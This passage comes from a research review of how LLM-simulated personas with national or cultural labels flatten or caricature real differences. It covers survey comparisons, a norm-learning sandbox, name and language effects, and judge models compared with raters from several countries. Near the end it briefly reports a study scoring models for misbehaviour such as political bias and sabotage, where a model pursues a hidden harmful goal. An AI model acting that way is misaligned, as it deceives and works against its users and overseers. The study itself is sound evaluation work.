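| Only the country, for "an average human being" | 184–501% | 1.4 to 2.2 times |
| A one-line description with a country added, which a model had expanded into a full profile | 44–99% | 0.7 to 1.0 times |
| A long list of attributes in a fixed template | 14–59% | 0.4 to 0.8 times |

The one-line descriptions came from an existing collection. The model expanded each into a profile with a name, age, gender, race, birthplace, appearance, experience and personality, then answered the survey as that character. This method resembles how benchmark designers write personas, and it did best on this measure. It usually understated the differences somewhat and never exaggerated them overall.

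Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, scored 99% overall on the World Values Survey, but its results for individual countries were less accurate. Kenya's divergence from the average was nearly twice what it should have been, while Australia's and India's were less than half. These errors happened to cancel out, so a designer who relied on the overall score would miss them.

The attribute lists compressed the differences most because the program drew religion, politics, personality and other attributes from the same pool for every country. A simulated Indian was as likely as a simulated American to get any given religion. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the compression may come from this sampling as well as from the models.

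Yet the attribute lists most often came closest to each country's real answers, which was possible because the real differences between countries were small. Giving all six countries the same average answers to the World Values Survey questions would have produced an error of 0.022, while the median error of the simulations was 0.235. A designer who chose a method purely for its accuracy would therefore tend to choose the one that removed most of the differences between cultures.

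### Variety within a country

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured how much people within each of 12 countries differ from one another, which CDP doesn't measure. Each persona was a description of about 60 words based on a real survey respondent, including age, gender, country, religion and trust in others. The model answered a question as that person, and Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones.

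The ratio was 0.65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and 0.60 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both models produced too little variety, even though the personas were as varied as the real respondents. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of social simulation by Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), also warns that varied starting profiles do not guarantee varied behaviour.

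Some loss of spread is unavoidable. Two people with the same 60-word description may disagree, and a model that makes the best single guess for each description will give them the same answer. Ziaei calculated that such a model would keep about 31% of the spread on average, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean a model ignores the personas. But a model that Ziaei trained on survey answers had a ratio of 0.87 for Britain and 0.11 for Nigeria, so for Nigeria it also lost differences the descriptions could have predicted.

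The usual training of chatbots seems to cause much of the flattening. Before this training, Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 1.22, which was about the same for Western and other countries. After another group trained it to follow instructions, the ratio was 0.81 for the five Western countries and 0.43 for the other seven. Designers add cultural labels mainly to cover countries outside the West, where this model's characters varied least.

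Models sometimes replace the variety in real answers with the answer their developers would presumably approve of, whatever the country, rather than with a national stereotype. One survey question asks whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale where 1 means never. The model trained on the survey answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, and so did GPT-4o. The real Kenyan average was 3.44. A benchmark built this way would have no characters who think such violence can be justified, so it wouldn't test how a target agent deals with them.

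Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a similar loss across six smaller models and 14 countries. The average dissimilarity between answers from people in different countries was 37.9 for real people and between 17.5 and 31.2 for the models' personas. Training on survey data brought the models closer to the real answers but cut the dissimilarity to below 11. These scores reflect both differences between countries and differences between individuals.

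### How flattening and caricature occur together

A simulation can flatten differences within countries and, by doing so, exaggerate differences between them. Suppose 60% of people in country A say yes to a question and 40% in country B do. If the model gives every character the majority answer of their country, everyone in A says yes and everyone in B says no. This removes all variety within each country and increases the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 100. If the real figures were 60% and 55%, the same rule would make everyone in both countries say yes, and the gap would disappear.

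This may explain why a country label alone produced such high CDP figures. All 300 simulated Kenyans received the same prompt about an average human being born in Kenya, which provided little basis for differences among them.

A model can bring two countries' averages closer together while making the groups easier to tell apart. Suppose the real averages on a ten-point scale are 4 and 7, with answers in both countries spread widely around them. If a model answers 5 for everyone in the first country and 6 for everyone in the second, the gap shrinks from three points to one, but the two groups no longer share any answers, so the CDP rises above 100%. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that prompts naming a country moved the average only part of the way to that country's real position and produced answers much more concentrated than people's.

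Another measure of stereotyping is the share of variation in answers that a label explains. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that this share is far too high in models' simulated answers. In a large American survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but in the simulated answers they explained 60–69%. When the label was country, the share was also too high in two Claude models and a large Llama model for nearly all of the 32 combinations of question and country.

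Flattening accounts for part of such a rise. Suppose a label explains 10 of 100 units of variance and the other 90 lie within the groups. If a model keeps 60% of the standard deviation within each group, the 90 units fall to 0.6² × 90 = 32.4. The label then explains 10/42.4, or 24%, of the variance with the groups' averages unchanged. For the label to explain 60% with the same averages, the model would have to keep only about 27% of the standard deviation within each group. So unless the flattening was that severe, the models must also have pushed the groups' averages apart.

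### From survey answers to conduct

A character in a conversation has to react to what someone else has just said, so the cultural label may matter less than it does when a survey respondent chooses a number. Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, came closer to conversation by simulating an experiment in which 7,286 people from 15 countries read a news article about the economy. Some versions of the article blamed politicians or immigrants. GPT-3.5 received each participant's demographic details and rated, from 1 to 7, how persuaded that person would be.

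Naming the country brought the simulated answers closer to the real ones, but most of the differences between countries were still much too small. Greek participants were 1.11 points more persuaded than the average country, while simulated Greeks were only 0.22 points more persuaded. Swedish participants were 0.78 points less persuaded than average, and simulated Swedes only 0.04 points less. The simulated readers also reacted much more strongly than real ones to the article itself. When the article blamed immigrants, agreement fell by 0.11 points among real readers and by 0.75 among simulated ones.

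GPT-3.5 is too old to show what a current model would do, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model which exaggerates national differences in a survey will also exaggerate them in conversation. The partner's words could outweigh the label, as the article did. As Taillandier and colleagues point out, a believable conversation is not evidence that people would behave that way.

Cheng and colleagues suggest applying the caricature tests to the full text of a multi-turn simulation. For the sale of the $650 phone, a designer could compare 100 conversations with an Egyptian seller, 100 with a seller of no stated nationality, and 100 with an Egyptian who has nothing to sell. If the Egyptian seller talked less about the phone and more about Egypt, the exaggeration score would rise. The designer would also need recordings of real Egyptians selling phones to find out how much the nationality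 label should change the sale.

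## Experiments on agents that meet culturally labelled characters

A stereotyped character changes what the target agent has to do to score well. When the target plays Tarek, the Egyptian phone seller, it can safely appear faithful to the persona by haggling loudly. When Tarek is the partner, the target has to work out what he wants, either by listening to him or by guessing from his nationality.

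Suppose 70% of a country's hosts expect guests to turn down the first offer of food. One model always turns it down, so it is right 70% of the time with a realistic mix of hosts. Another adjusts to the individual host and is right 85% of the time. If the designer makes every host follow the norm, the first model is always right while the second still makes some mistakes, so their ranking reverses even though neither model has changed.

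Some designers also make success depend on following the norm, so the partner agrees to a request only if the target has shown the right manners. The test then can't include hosts who don't care about the first offer, because the prompt rules out that behaviour.

A judge can favour typical characters too. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model play users from ten East and Southeast Asian regions who ask an assistant for practical help. One is a Malaysian Chinese father arranging a tea ceremony at a hotel for his child's wedding. The assistant sees only the conversation, so it has to infer the relevant customs from what he writes. The judge is also given his background, and rates the conversation's realism partly by its "cultural typicality", meaning how common the situation is within his group. Some fathers in that group want no ceremony, but a conversation with one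 of them would be rated less realistic.

Tan and colleagues compared the judge with 42 people from matching regions. On a five-point scale, the judge's ratings were within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time, while the people agreed with one another 87.5% of the time. All the rated conversations were simulated, with none from real users for comparison. Tan and colleagues recommend adding some dialogues written by people, and warn that persona labels can reduce varied communities to stereotypes.

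### A goal that depends on a norm

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, published in November 2026, makes success depend on a norm. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether models can learn customs by repeatedly meeting the same kind of person. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote the 1,264 scenarios: 359 for Japan, 333 for New Zealand, 242 for Saudi Arabia, 216 for France and 114 for China.

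In one scenario, the target manages an orchard and wants a long-term freight contract from Stacey Wilson, a 41-year-old logistics director in New Zealand. Stacey's three norms are that the target should be direct and honest about expectations, appeal to common sense, and not try to bargain after they reach an agreement. Scenarios whose norms come from CultureBank, the collection of social media comments, have only one norm each.

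The target has no persona. Its prompt contains its goal, the setting, Stacey's name and their relationship, but no separate country label, so it has to infer the country from details such as the town of Hastings. Stacey's prompt forbids her to agree if the target has missed even one norm, however persuasive the target is. She can turn cold or refuse, but she can't explain what went wrong, whereas the partner in SocialCC eventually explains a custom that the target has missed.

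These rules make listening difficult. A conversation has at most four turns of one or two sentences each, so asking Stacey how she likes to do business uses up a turn, and she isn't allowed to answer directly. Taken literally, the rules also make her third norm impossible to satisfy in time, because the target can't show that it respects an agreement until there is one.

The judge then gives the target a "social reputation" score of 1 if it demonstrated every norm on the list, 0 if it left something out and −1 if it committed any breach. Getting the contract doesn't affect the score, because success also depends on things like persuasiveness. Giving all characters from a culture the same norms is reasonable for an experiment on learning, since a model would struggle to learn a norm from partners who disagree about it. But this excludes a New Zealander who enjoys reopening a deal, so the score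 doesn't measure whether the target would notice that she differs from the norm.

### Learning from earlier conversations

Liu and colleagues tested six small open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A larger one, Gemma4-31B from Google, played the partners and also served as the judge. Each model played 50 scenarios per country three times over, in four ways:

- with no help
- with an instruction to think for one sentence about its goal and the relevant norms before each reply
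- with a memory of the partner's beliefs and desires, which it could update at every turn
- with a "reflective" memory, for which it reviewed each finished conversation and the change in its reputation, then wrote down the norms it had inferred

Reflective memory gave the highest average for all six models. The table shows scores without help and with reflective memory. The researchers tested the last, larger model separately, and the average covers only the six small models.

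| Model | China | Japan | Saudi Arabia | France | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.01 / 0.23 | −0.05 / 0.23 | 0.15 / 0.35 | 0.22 / 0.38 | 0.33 / 0.51 |
| Gemma4-E2B | −0.25 / 0.02 | −0.28 / 0.02 | −0.04 / 0.24 | 0.01 / 0.15 | 0.27 / 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.47 / −0.10 | −0.27 / −0.12 | −0.11 / 0.01 | −0.24 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.26 / −0.18 | −0.21 / −0.07 | −0.11 / 0.08 | −0.19 / 0.07 | 0.40 / 0.37 |
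| Llama3-8B | −0.29 / −0.21 | −0.27 / −0.18 | −0.15 / 0.01 | −0.13 / 0.07 | 0.18 / 0.17 |
| Llama3-3B | −0.27 / −0.16 | −0.38 / −0.27 | −0.25 / −0.13 | −0.15 / −0.01 | 0.17 / 0.26 |
| Average | −0.26 / −0.07 | −0.24 / −0.07 | −0.09 / 0.09 | −0.08 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.05 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.23 / 0.37 | 0.21 / 0.39 | 0.36 / 0.50 |

New Zealand had the highest score in all 24 combinations of small model and method, and China and Japan had the two lowest in 23 of them. Reflective memory raised the average by 0.18 to 0.20 in the other four countries but by only 0.06 in New Zealand.

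Part of this improvement comes from repetition. When a model replays a scenario, its memory always includes the norms it wrote down after playing it before. Reflective memory raised Gemma4-E4B's score by 0.12 on new scenarios and 0.21 on repeated ones, and Qwen3-8B's score by 0.06 and 0.18, respectively. So the models did learn something they could use in new scenarios, but less than the table suggests.

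### What the stereotype check can establish

The finding that 90% of the scenarios are free of stereotyping comes from a sample of 100, with 20 from each country. If the researchers had drawn all 100 at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 94%. That range would mean that about 70 to 220 of the 1,264 scenarios contain a noticeable stereotype.

The figure for a single country is much less certain. The paper says most of the flagged scenarios concerned Japanese women but gives no exact count. If seven of the ten did, the rate for Japan would be 35%, with an interval from about 18% to 57%. Because Japan accounts for 28% of all scenarios but only 20% of the sample, the estimated rate for the whole set would then rise from 10% to about 13%. A country with no flagged scenarios out of 20 could still have a true rate as high as 14%.

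Liu and colleagues validated the scenarios but considered it unnecessary to validate the norms, reasoning that these came from existing human sources. But models wrote the CultureBank entries, so a scenario with a plausible Japanese manager and office could pass the check even if the manager's hidden rules described a caricature.

The characters are also less varied in age than real people. About 90% are between 25 and 54, and fewer than 1% are over 65, because many of the norms concern business. If older and younger people differ in how strictly they follow a custom, the scenarios will mostly not show that difference.

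### Why New Zealand scores highest

Liu and colleagues suggest that the country gaps could reflect biases in the models' training data. The results for larger models partly support this. Without help, the gap between New Zealand and China is 0.68 for Qwen3-8B and 0.41 for Qwen3-32B. A larger model probably has more knowledge of Chinese customs, but a substantial gap remains.

*CultureForest* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the source of many of the sandbox's norms, found country gaps in much stronger models too. OpenAI's o3 averaged 60 on a scale from −100 to 100 when answering open-ended questions about what to do in 53 countries and regions, but its scores for its best and worst countries were 72 points apart. Different models tended to do well on the same countries. A different judge scored these answers, which makes it less likely that country gaps in general are a quirk of Gemma4-31B.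 But both tests take norms from the Cultural Atlas, so any problems with those norms could affect both.

Liu and colleagues used embeddings to compare the norms that models wrote in their reflective memories with the true norms. The similarity was higher for France and China than for Japan and New Zealand, even though the models scored among their worst in China and best in New Zealand. Liu and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty using norms rather than inferring them. But embedding similarity mostly reflects shared topics, so an inferred norm that mentions Qi, the life energy of traditional Chinese medicine, may look accurate even if it gets the custom wrong.

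A simpler explanation is that New Zealand's norms require little adaptation. Stacey wants clear, honest and practical proposals, which a chatbot tends to produce anyway. One Chinese norm is that people in traditional medicine emphasise prevention and food as medicine, guided by a belief in Qi. A patient can politely describe her symptoms without demonstrating that. One Japanese norm is that the host usually gives a short speech before business begins, which a guest can't demonstrate. These are only three examples, but they show that a low score can come from the kind of norm rather than from ignorance of the country.

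The chance of a perfect score also depends on the number of norms in a scenario. If a target has a 70% chance of showing any one norm, and the chances are independent, it has a 70% chance of a perfect score in a scenario with one norm and a 34% chance in a scenario with three. A country with a larger share of three-norm scenarios would therefore look harder, and the paper doesn't report how many norms each country's scenarios have.

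The judge seems a less likely cause, but the evidence can't rule it out. Two people checked 60 verdicts, about 12 per country if the sample was evenly spread, and accepted 55 (91.67%). If all five errors fell in one country, more than a third of its checked verdicts would be wrong. The same model also plays the partner, so how it represents a Chinese custom affects both the reaction the target sees and the target's score.

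Replaying the scenarios with the countries swapped would help separate these explanations. If models also did badly when Stacey applied the Japanese norms in Hastings, the difficulty would lie in the norms themselves. If they did badly only when the character was Japanese, the label would be affecting the target or the judge.

### Reversed norms and partners without a country

Liu and colleagues also ran a small test in which recalling a national stereotype couldn't help. They took three norms from each country, removed the mentions of culture and reversed part of each norm by hand. A rule to respect seniors became a rule to respect children, and a rule that customers should be polite became one that they should be rude. Every partner was named "Agent 12345" and had the culture "Unknown".

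Gemma4-E4B scored −0.422 in these 15 scenarios without help, far below its average of 0.13 in the ordinary ones. With reflective memory it scored −0.033. It can't have recalled these rules from text about any country, so the improvement is evidence that it learned from the partners' reactions and its own reputation scores. Its score was still slightly negative, so it had only partly learned the rules.

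The improvement of 0.39 is very uncertain because it comes from only 15 scenarios. If the improvement varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.7, its standard error would be 0.7/√15, or 0.18, and its 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.8. The upward trend from one episode to the next was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Three norms per country are far too few to compare countries, and the experiment tested only one model.

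The low starting score doesn't show how much the models normally rely on national stereotypes, because the test removes the country and reverses the norm at the same time. Being rude to a shop assistant also goes against ordinary manners almost everywhere. Two further conditions would separate these effects. Giving Agent 12345 the original norms would show how much the country cues had helped, as measured by any drop in the score. Giving a Japanese partner the reversed norms would show whether the target keeps following the stereotype after the partner has reacted badly to it.

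### Changing only a name

Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, varied only the user's name, drawing on 900 popular first names from 30 countries. Each prompt began "My name is [name]" and asked for advice about food, clothing or traditions. A judge decided whether the reply presumed a particular culture, for example by putting a dish from that culture first. The researchers then subtracted the rate of such replies when the same questions were asked without a name.

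Most replies didn't presume a culture, but more of them did when a name was present. The rate rose from 0.1% without a name to 5% with one for clothing, and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. The effect was strongest for East Asian, Russian and Indian names. The judge matched human labels 91% of the time, so its errors could be as large as these rates. Subtracting the baseline does remove errors that occur equally with and without a name.

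When several countries shared a name, the models often favoured one of them. The name Jun raised the rate of Japanese suggestions by about 20 percentage points, Chinese ones by 10 and Filipino ones by 3. When asked for the possible origins of Canadian names, the models usually listed Canada, but for 92.5% of the names they listed it and then chose another country when they had to pick one. The figure was 55% for British and Brazilian names.

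This matters in the sandbox because the target sees the partner's name but no country label. If a Filipino partner were named Jun, the target might adapt to Japanese customs and lose points for guessing his origin wrong, even if it knew Filipino customs well.

Pawar and colleagues measured advice to a user, not behaviour towards another character. *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game* comes closer to measuring such behaviour. In a trust game, one player decides how much money to hand to another, who may return some of it. The 2024 study varied names to signal gender and race, but didn't compare nationalities. It had three small models predict the amount invested, and detected biases. The study used the expected value over all the amounts a model might give, which can reveal differences too small to show up in a single answer.

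The same approach would work for the sale of the $650 phone. A researcher could name the seller Zane in half the conversations and Tarek in the other half, while keeping the seller's lines identical. Any systematic difference in the buyer's offers would then come from the name. Comparing only two names would be risky, though, because they may also suggest different ages or classes.

A name is only one way to signal a background. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six such cues across seven models and four writing and advice tasks. The cues gave highly correlated results overall, but the choice of cue could still change the conclusions about bias. A target that treats Tarek and Zane alike might still react to the sentence "I am from Egypt".

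### Changing only the language

Language can change a negotiation even when the personas stay the same. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash bargain over 12 Craigslist items in English and Korean. Across 432 attempted negotiations, they reached agreement 77.3% of the time in Korean and 52.5% in English. The difference appeared when the buyer's persona was neutral or "headstrong", while cooperative buyers nearly always reached a deal in both languages. Qwen3.7 Flash also reached agreement more often in Korean, by 13.9 percentage points.

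A designer who gave Korean characters Korean dialogue and American characters English dialogue could easily mistake this result for a national difference in stubbornness. The experiment included no human negotiators, so it doesn't show which language produced more realistic behaviour.

In the sandbox, Gemma4-E4B with reflective memory scored 0.35 on Saudi scenarios in English and 0.54 in Arabic, above its 0.51 for New Zealand in English. But using the local language made almost no difference to its scores for China and Japan, so English dialogue probably isn't the reason those two countries came last.

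### Simulated and real customers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants formed two groups, white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Users brought customer service tasks, such as exchanging a keyboard, to an agent played by OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 40 people in each group completed four tasks each, drawn from a set of 18.

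The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated user. At each level, they took the difference between its success rates with real and simulated users, then averaged these differences to get a calibration error. They then tried two changes to the simulated user, adding a typical name and city (such as Ramesh from Mumbai) and limiting polite phrases. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34. All figures except the success rates are in percentage points, and a negative change is an improvement.

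| Real users | Agent's success rate | Calibration error | Change with name and city | Change with less politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 | not tested | −5.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 | not tested | −2.6 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 | −7.9 | −6.2 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 | +8.6 | −4.2 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

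The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. The calibration errors are also too noisy to rank the countries. Each group completed only about 27 tasks at each level, so even a perfect simulation would have an error of several points by chance.

A clearer difference is that the simulated users were too polite. They used words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 15.6% to 21.4% for the five groups of real users in the table. The simulation differed from every group far more than the groups differed from one another. Among 45 failed conversations of each kind, real users were at fault in 62.2% and simulated users in 40%.

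Adding a country made the simulation more accurate for India, less accurate for Kenya and about the same for Nigeria, although the researchers noticed no stereotyped language or cultural references. Limiting politeness, which requires no information about the country, helped almost as much for India and also helped for Kenya. These changes are noisy too, partly because the researchers sorted the tasks into new levels each time. But they suggest that a designer should correct the ways a simulated person differs from people in general before adding a nationality.

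Replacing GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with a stronger one won't necessarily solve the problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than the real ones, and more capable models did not always simulate users more realistically.

Exchanging a keyboard requires little knowledge of local manners, so national differences may be larger at a family dinner or in a salary negotiation. The social benchmarks that cover such situations don't make this comparison. Models play all the partners in SocialCC, the simulated town and the sandbox, so it is unknown whether a tested agent that does well with a simulated Saudi host would also do well with a real one.

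## Judges compared with surveys and with raters from each country

A judge model evaluating a persona labeled "Saudi" can underestimate how much countries differ and apply much the same standards of manners to every country, or overestimate it and mark the character down for not fitting a stereotype. Researchers have begun to check for these errors by comparing models' expectations with survey results, and their verdicts with those of people from those countries.

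### Everyday behaviour in 90 societies

The largest check, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), uses a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario combines one of 15 behaviours with one of ten situations, such as arguing at a party or bargaining in a restaurant. Four models estimated the average rating for every scenario in every society.

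Within a typical society, the models' estimates of ordinary manners across the 150 scenarios correlated strongly with the survey averages (0.83 to 0.87). Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a society's averages than 82% of that society's own respondents did, and the other three models came closer than about half of them.

The models did much worse at estimating how societies differ. In the table, the first column of figures divides the spread of a model's 90 estimates for a scenario by the spread of the 90 survey averages, so 1 would mean the estimated differences were the right size. The second shows how well the model identified which societies were stricter and which more permissive. Both are averages over the 150 scenarios. The last column multiplies the two to give the slope of a regression line, which is roughly how much the model's estimates differ between two societies whose survey averages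 are one point apart.

| Model | Size of differences | Correlation with the surveyed pattern | Estimated difference per surveyed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

If people in one society rate singing at a party one point higher than the average society does, GPT-5 would typically put that society only about 0.13 points above the model's average estimate. This figure is rough because it multiplies two averages, and the models did better on scenarios where societies differ more. Eriksson and colleagues calculated slopes over all the scenarios together and found values between 0.17 and 0.44, depending on the model and the region. Even at the highest slope, the model's estimates reproduce less than half of the surveyed difference.

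If the ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.23 means that a model correctly picks the stricter of two randomly chosen societies about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A correlation of 0.33 raises this to about 61%.

None of the survey's samples was nationally representative, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. But its national averages for three values correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from representative surveys. GPT-5's accuracy also hardly changed when Eriksson and colleagues had it estimate the ratings of university students instead of people in general. The makeup of the samples is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors.

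### Why larger differences would not help

The models underestimate cultural differences, but scaling up the differences they estimate would make the estimates less accurate, because the models so often get the direction of a difference wrong.

Suppose we measure each society's distance from the average in units that give the surveyed distances a variance of 1. If a model's estimates have a standard deviation of *s* in these units and a correlation of *r* with the survey, then

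mean squared error = 1 + s² − 2rs

A model that gave every society the same estimate would have s = 0 and an error of 1. With GPT-5's averages, r = 0.27 and s = 0.49, the error is 1 + 0.49² − 2 × 0.27 × 0.49 = 0.98, which is hardly better. Scaling its estimates so that the differences were as large as the real ones would raise the error to 1 + 1 − 0.54 = 1.46. The error is lowest when s equals r, which for GPT-5 means differences about 27% of their real size.

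By this measure, all four models underestimated cultural differences but were too confident about them. A prompt that only pushed a judge to allow more for nationality would therefore often lead it to make more mistakes.

### Kissing, bargaining and local languages

The models matched the survey much better for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's correlation with the surveyed pattern averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models matched the survey better for behaviours that respondents considered vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in such behaviour, though they caution that the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

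GPT-5's correlations for bargaining (0.12) and arguing (0.16) were among the weakest, and both subjects often appear in social simulations. A judge that deducts points because Egyptians supposedly expect haggling, or because the Japanese supposedly avoid open disagreement, would rely on the kind of knowledge GPT-5 mostly lacked.

Using the survey's local languages helped modestly. When Eriksson and colleagues did this with 30 scenarios in 16 societies, correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimated differences between societies grew, which removed 22–69% of the compression. But when they tested four societies in each of four languages, the added differences matched the survey better for only two of the models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the surveyed differences between them in either English or Arabic.

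### Whose manners apply without a label

Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate the scenarios without naming a society. Three models' ratings were closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by those for the United States.

This default was closer to the norms the models attributed to Americans than to the norms Americans reported in surveys. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close their surveyed norms were to a model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. A model judging a persona with no stated nationality may therefore apply the norms it attributes to Americans.

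*The Culture Within* found a similar default in three smaller open models, which gave advice on situations based on customs from the Cultural Atlas. When the prompt didn't name a country, their advice matched the documented custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the other 70. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7–9 points. So a country label corrects part of the default, even if the model's knowledge of the country is poor.

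### Sixty raters in 12 countries

Estimating a survey average is different from judging a conversation. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) came closer to judging conversations by comparing judges with raters in 12 countries. It studied misbehaviour by AI assistants rather than manners between characters, but the judge similarly reads a text and decides whether someone behaved badly.

Sixty people, five per country, each read 31 vignettes, which were short conversations or passages written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They decided whether the AI in each vignette had shown the bad behaviour, partly shown it or not shown it. The vignettes cover 11 questions about what counts as the bad behaviour, such as whether helping with a practical task endorses the false belief behind it. In one vignette, the AI rejects *usog*, a folk explanation for illness in the Philippines, but agrees to help keep a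 log for a doctor.

The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries for only one of the 11 questions. Ayad and colleagues take this as evidence that a judge with one universal standard may miss how people in different countries see AI behaviour. But the majority answers can differ by chance even if people in every country hold the same views. Suppose that 60% of people in each country would answer yes to a question. With about 15 ratings per country (five raters and roughly three vignettes per question), the majority would come out as no in about 21% of countries, and all 12 countries would agree only about 6% of the time. If 80% would answer yes everywhere, all 12 would agree about 95% of the time.

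The closer split is plausible, because raters from the same country often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.28 overall, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and ranged from 0.54 in Nigeria to 0.10 in France. Claude also adapted each vignette to the country, so a Filipino rater who read about *usog* and a German rater who read about something else may have disagreed because of the different texts rather than different standards.

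The two best judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each scored 0.63 on a similar scale against the majority answers. They did best in the countries where people agreed most with one another. Ayad and colleagues also report that judges changed their answers between countries less than people did, but give no figure. Some of that gap would appear even if the judges were right, because a small group's majority answer changes by chance.

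But disagreement among raters can't always explain a judge's failure. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), five model judges and people from five African communities rated how well AI-generated stories fitted each community's culture. Agreement within each group was about the same for AmaXhosa and Luo raters, yet the judges' scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.89 with the Luo ratings and only 0.26 to 0.40 with the AmaXhosa ratings. A designer who validated a judge only with Luo raters would overestimate how well it performs for AmaXhosa users.

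### When a country changes the whole test

Ayad and colleagues then tested 13 models on six kinds of misbehaviour, with scenarios for no particular country and for each of the 12 countries. Gemini 3 Flash scored how strongly the behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10.

Adding a country changed some scores a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 for political bias without a country and 2.72 across the 12 countries. Kimi K2's score for sabotage, where the prompt instructs the model to pursue a hidden harmful goal, rose from 4.67 to 8.31. Ayad and colleagues conclude that tests without a cultural setting can't predict how models behave with users around the world.

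Smaller movements are hard to interpret because the averages for each country and for no country come from only nine conversations each. The paper's confidence intervals imply a standard error of about one point for many of these averages. Twelve averages with that much noise would typically span about 3.3 points from highest to lowest even if the country had no effect. Kimi K2, the model whose scores varied most, had an average span of 4.56 points. For 14 of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour, the difference between the scores with and without a country has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. Chance alone would produce about four, so some of the differences are probably real.

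But a real difference in scores does not have to mean that nationality affected the judge, or even the model's general behaviour, because adding a country also changed the topics of the conversations. The political scenarios without a country dealt with the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while those set outside the West brought in religion and colonial history. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may take sides in an American party dispute but stay neutral in a dispute about colonial rule, and its scores would then differ because of the topic.

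The simulated user and the judge's instructions also changed with the country, and Gemini 3 Flash served as both user and judge throughout. The results therefore can't support the paper's claim that judges without cultural information miss these changes in behaviour. Testing that claim would require judges to score the same conversations with and without the information.

### Lenient judges and lenient groups

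A judge can also appear to share a group's standards because it avoids giving low scores. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Jury Duty* with multimodal judges, which read images as well as text. They made 626 image-question pairs about food, fashion and architecture, half with American subjects and half with Chinese ones. Standards can differ between the two countries. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China may see it as fresh and reliable.

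Five American and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, gave ratings from 1 to 5. Raters within each group mostly agreed, but the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12. A single figure for "agreement with humans" would therefore depend almost entirely on which group the researchers asked.

The six judges rated the American and Chinese images almost the same, giving the American ones 0.16 points more. American raters gave the American images 2.20 points more than the Chinese ones, while Chinese raters gave them 0.85 points less. The judges' ratings of the Chinese images differed from the American raters' by 1.83 points on average, but from the Chinese raters' by only 0.94.

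Much of this apparent preference for Chinese taste comes from how rarely the judges gave low ratings. Only 6–16% of each judge's ratings were a 1 or a 2. The Chinese raters gave higher ratings than the American raters on most of the disputed items, so a judge that rarely went below 3 ended up closer to the Chinese raters. Lee and colleagues chose these items because they divide the groups, and a different selection could have put the same judges closer to the American raters.

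Telling the judges to answer as Americans only partly helped them match the American raters. Even under the most effective American persona, the judges gave ratings of 2 or lower only 22–27% of the time to items that the American raters had scored that low. On Chinese images, five of the six judges stayed closer to the Chinese raters than to the American raters, whichever persona they had. Showing the judges five examples of human ratings made their ratings of Chinese images less like the Americans', even when the examples came from American raters. The judges' own country of origin had only a small effect.

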